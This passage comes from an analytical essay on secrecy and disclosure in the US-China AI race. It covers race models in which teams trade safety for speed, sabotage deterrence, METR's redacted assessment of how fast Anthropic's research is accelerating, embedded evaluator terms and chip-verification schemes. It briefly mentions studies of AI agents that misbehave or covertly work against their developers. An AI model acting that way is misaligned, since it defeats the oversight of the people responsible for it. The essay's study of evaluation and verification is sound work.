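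Here the strong hide among the weak, so unraveling would start with the weak states. A state far from superintelligence could show that it was harmless by opening its laboratories. If six of the nine harmless states did so, each of the remaining four would have a 25% chance of being the leader, and the rival would take their silence as a sign of strength and attack them all. The leader can therefore stay hidden only if weaker states have their own reasons to keep quiet.

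The likelihood of sabotage is a matter of judgment. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. Delaney adds that if Washington thought this outcome very likely, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

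So far the United States, the leader in AI, has not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe the country as publicly committed to winning a technological race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest with no decisive defeat approaching. If either view changed, the motive to hide capabilities would become much stronger.

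### What a laggard gains from seeming close

A government that is behind in AI has the more familiar motive for ambiguity, which is to hide weakness. A rival that knew the size of the gap might drive a harder bargain over trade or territory, and allies and investors might turn to the leader.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed how much a laggard can gain by appearing close to the leaders. The Chinese company had reportedly trained the reasoning model for under $6 million. After the release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Anyone could verify R1's ability by downloading and testing it, but it was much harder to check how DeepSeek had achieved it. Dodge and Hochberg think the company almost certainly trained R1 on the outputs of Western models,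 which would mean that China was further behind than it appeared.

Appearing close to the leader also carries risks for a laggard. One that seems about to overtake everyone invites sabotage, and one that seems level with the leader may prompt the leader to speed up. A laggard would probably do best to appear slightly behind. If leaders understate their progress and laggards overstate theirs, they end up looking alike. A leader that fears sabotage needs this pooling.

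### Reassurance while dominance is in doubt

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse its position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might do this to avoid a preventive attack. The task is hardest if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way everywhere indefinitely. In practice, rivals may need less reassurance because they doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for it, or that the United States would use it to threaten their survival.

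Suppose a rival would lose 30 units from a preventive war and 100 from American domination. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it holds back only if it puts the chance that the United States would abuse it below 30%. If it thinks the advantage is only 50% likely, it holds back as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 60%.

Promises are a poor substitute for this doubt. Making a large sacrifice to show peaceful intent proves little, because an aggressive government would do the same. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding war until it is dominant. A penalty for breaking the promise works better in theory, but it must exceed whatever an aggressive government would gain from domination. Patell and Guest consider keeping American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise, and acknowledge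 that such schemes are far outside normal policy.

Patell and Guest do not recommend hiding AI capabilities, and their argument supports doing so only in some cases. Leaving a rival uncertain about US capabilities keeps it calmer if the truth would alarm it more, but a rival that overestimates those capabilities would be calmer if it had proof of their real extent.

Reassuring rivals can also remove the uncertainty that made them easier to reassure. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons projects in Special Access Programs, and Patell and Guest suggest fuller reports to Congress on any that involve weapons derived from AI. They warn that rivals might infer from this change that such weapons are coming. To prove completely that its AI is no threat, a state would have to show that the AI systems rivals know about can't threaten them, or would refuse to, and that it has no secret ones.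 Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

### The case against doubt

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty. She defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is the approach to AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. A state that can't tell whether a rival's measures are defensive assumes the worst and responds in kind, which alarms the rival in turn. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Uncertainty about arsenals was only one cause of those crises, because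 the superpowers were also disputing who would control Berlin and Korea.

Kreps wants AGI to arrive quickly and with moderate openness, meaning that governments could see test results and the scale of training while the details of the models stayed private. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Kreps explains why both sides would be better off with openness, but not why either would go first. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage.

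The threat of sabotage makes errors more dangerous. Arnold imagines Washington discovering a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips and mistaking it for a rush to build superintelligence, when Beijing only wants to offer cloud computing across the country. The rival in the earlier example attacks when it puts the chance of imminent success above 20%. Suppose 5% of projects really are on the verge of success, and the rival's spies flag 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. A flagged project therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is enough for the rival to attack, even though about 70% of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

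Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that such errors are a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM as a policy. They want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and expect the threat of sabotage to push states toward inspections. In their view, a state that fortified its project and refused all demands for transparency would confirm its hostile intentions. Rivals would again take silence as a sign of strength, this time because they had agreed to do so.

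Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) defend ambiguity about the threat itself, writing that "ambiguity can be an asset." American generals, for example, have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. MAIM leaves less room for ambiguity about capabilities than about intentions, because rivals that can't see a project can't tell when to stop it. Delaney notes that people who favor the standoff might even want AI developers to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could see what they were doing. That would be a lot to ask of a leader in AI because, as Arnold observes, a spy who can monitor a project may also be able to steal its secrets and catch up.

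### Hiding the data centers and refusing limits

Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. He and two colleagues at the research institute RAND had argued earlier that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to strike. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while learning as much as possible about them and keeping pace. Each would also make its own AI systems harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

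These aims partly conflict. Hiding data centers makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes it harder for a rival to judge how strong the hidden project is. China has the same problem with its missiles. A state could try to hide where its computers are while letting others test its models, but the tests would not show how much computing power it has, which is one of the main clues to what it will be able to build next.

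Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment that gives one side complete dominance. If rivals came to share this view, they would see no decisive moment to prevent, and the leader would lose its main reason for understating its progress.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any negotiated limits on AI. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help to design proteins, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat while American law makes the United States comply. Because China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, a limit that slowed everyone else would help it. They therefore dismiss the Chinese premier's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to set the rules, and want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead.

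The point about who benefits is a plausible reason for a leader to refuse limits, so outsiders can't take refusal as a sign of weakness. Their case against verification is less consistent. They deny that computing power can be inspected, yet the export controls they favor depend on knowing where advanced chips go. They are also confident that China is behind, which outsiders could not know if AI capability were as hard to observe as they claim.

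### Racing against a rival of known or unknown strength

Even without an attack, information about a rival could change how carefully each side builds its AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

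In Armstrong and colleagues' model, success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, which ranges from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). The model compares three conditions: no information, where teams don't know even their own capability; private information, where each team knows only its own; and public information, where every team knows every team's capability.

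If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and each knows only its own capability, each does best by setting its safety at its capability divided by 1.5, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 1.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster if it wins, however strong its rival was.

Suppose both capabilities become known and the rival's is only 0.6. The leader can choose full safety and still score 0.2. The rival could beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, which would make winning worth less than 0.4 to it. Losing is worth 0.5 to it, because the leader's AI is certain to work. The rival therefore doesn't compete, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to zero.

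If the rival's capability is 1.1 instead and the leader keeps its safety level at 0.8, the leader would score 0.4 and the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning would be worth almost 0.7 to the rival and losing only 0.4, so it would cut its safety that far. The leader must respond by cutting its own, and both keep cutting until the leader is at 0.2 and the rival at 0.1. At that point both score 1.0, the rival gains nothing by going lower, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

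In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. Public information makes both teams better off in the lopsided race but worse off in the close one. Whether it helps on average depends on how widely capabilities vary.

| Average chance of disaster (two teams, enmity 0.5) | Capabilities from 0 to 1.5 | Capabilities from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0% |
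| Private information | 33% | 8% |
| Public information | 30% | 16% |

With private information, the winner cuts corners only if it is weak, which means that both teams are weak. With public information, it cuts corners whenever the two teams are close in capability. Doubling the range of capabilities cuts the risk of this to a quarter when information is private, but only to about half when it is public.

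Teams that know nothing are the most careful, because they can't tell whether cutting corners is worth the risk. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that, as Brundage describes, developers know they can get stronger models by using more computing power and data.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model, using a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. A side whose score is 0.1 higher has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and over 99% when *m* is 50. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the extreme case, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when leads are highly decisive and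 enmity is high. In the case they plot, the two are equally risky when *m* is 6. Below that, cutting corners improves the odds so little that even close rivals become more careful.

The historical examples are suggestive at best. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program that he had allowed to move slowly, which fits the claim that close rivals speed up when they learn where they stand. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, but its neighbors had no nuclear programs to speed up, so the case is weak evidence about whether secrecy prevented one.

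The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and each regards the other as its main rival. Under these models, it is safer to leave both sides unsure of their relative strength if a small lead would decide who dominates, but openness is safer if Mazarr is right that no single lead will be decisive.

The models take each side's information as given, so they don't show whether a leader would choose to prove its strength. In the example above, a leader that was far ahead would want its rival to know, and one that was barely ahead would not, so silence would suggest a close race. But a leader that is far ahead may also have reason to hide it, because proof of a large lead could provoke sabotage. Its choice depends on whether it worries more that its rival will race or attack.

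### The race as an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 online participants as rival companies, which chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in every round, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

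The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. The company that had gone further by the end won a prize of 100, but it could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this rose with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe less often than those who faced 60%, and a separate test of their risk appetite did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor was the rival's last move. When the companies were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

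Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this finding is fragile. In the full analysis, it was statistically significant only after accounting for first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind tended to choose Unsafe less often.

The experiment can't show whether secrecy makes people more careful, because participants always saw their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk. Participants tended to match their rival's level of risk or caution, so openness about safety practices might help even where openness about capability makes a race worse. The participants were also ordinary people playing for small stakes, and a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with frontier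 language models as players and finds that they follow more extreme policies than people do.

### How AI differs from warheads

Unlike nuclear warheads, AI models are often available to outsiders, because companies sell access to them and leading Chinese companies increasingly let anyone download theirs. A government can therefore test much of what its rival has for the price of a subscription. The results are out of date, because companies use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in its model of an AI race. If a leader releases its models after four months and its rival releases immediately, a leader that seems two months ahead is really six months ahead. Public products thus set a minimum for estimates of a country's strength but no maximum. A leader can hide only the models it has not released, while a laggard can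 always hint that it has better models than the public has seen.

Data centers, like missile silos, are easy to see. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that it is hard to hide them underground. But a data center's use is harder to identify than a silo's, because the same facility can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Its size is also an unreliable guide to what its owner can achieve. DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure for R1 than American companies did for their leading models, partly because of better algorithms, according to its developers.

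A warhead count also stays useful for longer than an assessment of AI capabilities. Even China's expanding arsenal grew by only about 3% in SIPRI's latest yearly estimate. A new algorithm or a stolen model can change a country's position in AI within months, without any new construction. An inspection that proved a state was far from superintelligence would soon need repeating, so proof of weakness is less reassuring for AI than for nuclear weapons.

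Counting the chips in a country can also mislead. A data center in one country can train models for a company in another, whereas an American warhead stored in Europe remains American. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A count of chips in China would miss computing power obtained this way, and a count in the United States might attribute it to Americans.

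Governments own their warheads and know how many they have, but private companies build most frontier AI. Foreign governments may still see a company's AI as evidence of state power. Patell and Guest cite a study in which Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. But a government can't prove or conceal what its companies haven't told it. If Washington wanted to keep its rivals unsure, it would need the cooperation of companies that attract customers by showing what their AI can do.

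## AI developers: what they publish and what they hold back

AI companies sell capability, so they have a reason to advertise it, unlike governments with secret weapons. A developer that refused to let anyone test its product would lose customers to rivals that allowed it, much as the unraveling argument predicts. But this pressure applies only to what a company sells. In 2026 the leading American developers published impressive results but withheld information about their methods, the speed of their research and their strongest unreleased models.

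### Results on display

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch, a site that follows corrections to research, reported that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Proofs make good advertising because mathematicians can check them without access to the model. The manuscripts therefore gave verifiable evidence of what the model could do, but revealed much less to rivals about how OpenAI had built it.

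A company that shows only its successes can make a model look more reliable than it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their software. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The warning therefore had substance, but it also advertised the model to potential customers.

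By late November Anthropic had paused the release of its next frontier model. A British MP asked the Foreign Office whether ministers had discussed the pause with their US counterparts. In a reply published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister described regular contact on AI but did not mention the pause. When a developer announces a pause, its rivals learn that a new model exists but have to guess how capable it is.

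### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments, so better models can speed up the research that produces their successors. Knowing how much faster Anthropic's research has become would therefore help in judging both its lead over competitors and the danger to everyone else.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI, investigated how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

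METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or tunes its models to such tests less than others do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

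METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

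*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the removed material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious gap, because bottlenecks would help determine whether the acceleration continues. Mowshowitz also shows why released models are a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing. Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise kept its old pace, but an analyst who looked only at released models could argue this.

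Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

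The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had made a doubling the threshold for special concern in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's work on research plausibly explains the change. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

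Anthropic then had to describe its progress to investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. It said there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." It accepted the consequence of METR's finding without agreeing that a doubling had already happened. By December it said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

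### What evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. But testing a nearly finished model misses what happens while the company trains it and uses it internally. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

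In September 2026 the leading companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The next month, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions.

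OpenAI named four outside assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest training run of its kind for misbehavior that OpenAI's own checks missed. Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce and Apollo Research describe their terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively. Those terms differ from the ones for METR's completed assessment at Anthropic.

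| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and staff interviews | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and selected tests |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
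| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depend on removed information | How removals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also agreed not to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers will receive evidence that governments and the public will not.

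OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Under the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

Without the right to describe what is missing, a report stripped of its best evidence would look the same as one with only trivial cuts, and the company could hide a damaging removal among harmless ones. METR has used this right to report both unimportant and important removals. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated in the report that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies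 had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Removals were important at Anthropic when METR studied the speed of research.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12. Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's, which supports his view. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI.

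Anthropic has been more open with an evaluator it chose than with at least one official body. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The refusal may have been isolated, because in December the British government said its AI Security Institute had a strong relationship with the company and was still testing the most capable models before release.

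### Which motives the record supports

Trade secrecy is the best-supported explanation for what developers hold back. Anthropic gave it as the reason for its redactions, and the pattern of removals fits. A competitor could save months of work by learning which research methods speed up progress, but would gain little from evidence about whether AI agents misbehave.

Developers keep some secrets for safety reasons, such as the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found. It is harder to tell whether safety motivated the METR redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower race, and publishing details that helped competitors would speed it up. Anthropic would also lose its lead. A company would therefore withhold such details whether it cared only about safety or only about profit.

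These two motives have different implications when someone other than a competitor asks for the evidence. In November the business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4. She called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. She also accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

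Fear of a leak might justify refusing Byrne's second request, but fear of publication would not. The fear of a leak has some basis, since METR (2026) reported in August that it had had two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it regarded both as near misses. Its precautions include six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). OpenAI likewise screens Transluce's staff and supplies the devices they use on site. Security therefore helps explain who may handle the evidence, but a parliamentary committee could read a document on the company's premises.

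The suspicion that developers hide their progress to avoid regulation has less support. White's letter cites Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to propose that. Anthropic might still have preferred not to cross its own threshold in August, and publicly saying "not yet" helped it avoid saying that it had. But its private central estimate was also below two, so the statement was accurate, though incomplete.

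No available evidence shows that Anthropic removed anything from METR's report to please investors. The company's plan to sell shares gave it reasons both to disclose information and to withhold it, because faster progress could attract buyers, but a safety threshold that might force the company to slow down could deter them.

### Open weights and disputed costs in China

Leading Chinese developers publish more about their models than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Many release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the model. Their statements about training costs and chips are much harder to check.

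The figure of under $6 million that made DeepSeek's R1 famous shows how a true but narrow statement can mislead. It came from the company's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated a cost of about $5.6 million by multiplying about 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the full cost of building the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. The two figures could both be right, because the same chips can be used for many training runs.

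American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to be vague about their computing power. A developer that had used restricted chips would not want to admit it, but one that had used only permitted chips might also prefer not to reveal its suppliers. Outsiders therefore cannot infer a violation from silence.

When DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged that the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A simple explanation is that anyone could download V4 and compare it with its competitors, so users would soon have exposed an exaggeration. The statement also fits the more complicated argument that a laggard does best to appear slightly behind. The true gap was probably wider, because DeepSeek could not test its American competitors' unreleased models.

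A developer that is behind gives away less by publishing its methods, since the leaders may already know them. Free models also attract users who might otherwise choose an American product. Both reasons for publishing are plausible, but Chinese companies' releases do not show which matters more.

### What the law requires and who receives it

The EU's AI Act has the widest disclosure rules. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. They must also prepare technical documentation, including the computing power they used, and give it on request to regulators, who must protect trade secrets. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act frees developers of openly released models from some of the documentation, unless their models are powerful enough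 to pose what it calls systemic risk. Releasing the weights of such a model would therefore not exempt a Chinese developer that puts it on the European market.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

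New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

To protect investors, American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements or omissions. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about its acceleration threshold, but it did not oblige the company to publish the measurements behind its statement. A private developer with no plans to sell shares publicly does not have this general duty to disclose.

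None of these laws requires a developer to publish how fast AI is accelerating its research. California's law comes closest, because a company might have to mention the acceleration when it assesses the risks of its internal models. Even then, the company would report to a state office, in a summary it writes itself. Most of what the public knows about the speed of Anthropic's research therefore comes from an assessment the company agreed to voluntarily.

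### Whether the secrecy is justified

Anthropic's defenders can point out that publishing everything would probably have meant no assessment at all, because a company that expected to lose its research secrets would not have let METR in. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. The public still learned METR's main conclusion, which was unwelcome to Anthropic because the company had reported a less than twofold speed-up.

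The race models also support keeping a leader's methods secret, because publishing them could turn a lopsided race into a close and more dangerous one. They give less reason to hide the rate of progress, which a competitor cannot copy, although a competitor might hurry if it learned that a rival was moving faster.

Even full publication might not have settled the question. METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

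The same uncertainty is also an argument against the secrecy, because when evidence is ambiguous, readers need to see it to judge whether an evaluator has interpreted it well. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research is accelerating dangerously and would vote for new controls if that chance rose above 50%. METR then reports that research is accelerating dangerously, but with the evidence removed, so her vote depends on her opinion of METR. If she believes METR is right 80% of the time, her estimate rises to 63% and she votes for controls. If she believes it is right only 60% of the time, her estimate rises to 39% and she votes against them.

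Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that people answer such surveys unreliably. Those objections would have been hard to make from the survey's result alone.

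In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), speaking for herself and not for METR, extends the argument beyond any single company. Private audits work in accounting because the field has settled standards and readers know what an auditor's approval means. The study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods yet, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, so a private verdict depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment. She argues that nobody can develop proper standards while the evidence stays hidden. This is the strongest objection to the present arrangements, because giving evaluators better access under the same redaction terms would still leave other researchers unable to test their reasoning.

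Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. Legislators could then question METR's interpretation without giving competitors the research details. But they could not show the evidence to voters, and outside researchers still could not correct them.

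## Verification that answers some questions and leaves others open

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to trust METR, because an evaluator who has read secret evidence can't make others as certain as she is without revealing it. Engineers are trying to build devices that would check one agreed claim about an AI system and report only the result. Vaynman and Volpe assumed that nobody would devise such a narrow check when they forecast that AI would be a dead zone for arms control. Some of these devices now exist as prototypes, but even a perfect one would satisfy only some of the governments and companies that now prefer silence.

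### What there is to check

INF Treaty inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by physical measurements, including neutron emissions. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no comparable test that would reveal a dangerous system before it does harm.

Most proposals therefore measure the computation used to train a model, which is easier to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size before it starts and let monitors follow it. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's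 progress in AI without limiting that progress.

Computation is an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of training computation, and some models perform better when they compute for longer before answering a question. Daley accepts that negotiators would have to keep revising what they measure.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computation follows the rules and checking that no large undeclared computation is taking place. A device inside a data center can help with the first task, but it can't show that a state has no other data center.

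### Chip registers, sealed programs and a neutral data center

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, advanced AI chips and the data centers that hold them. A small "guarantee processor" attached to each chip would prove what the chip had done. Rival blocs that distrusted each other's designs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

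Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. A single doctored device would almost always get through, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to steal a powerful model.

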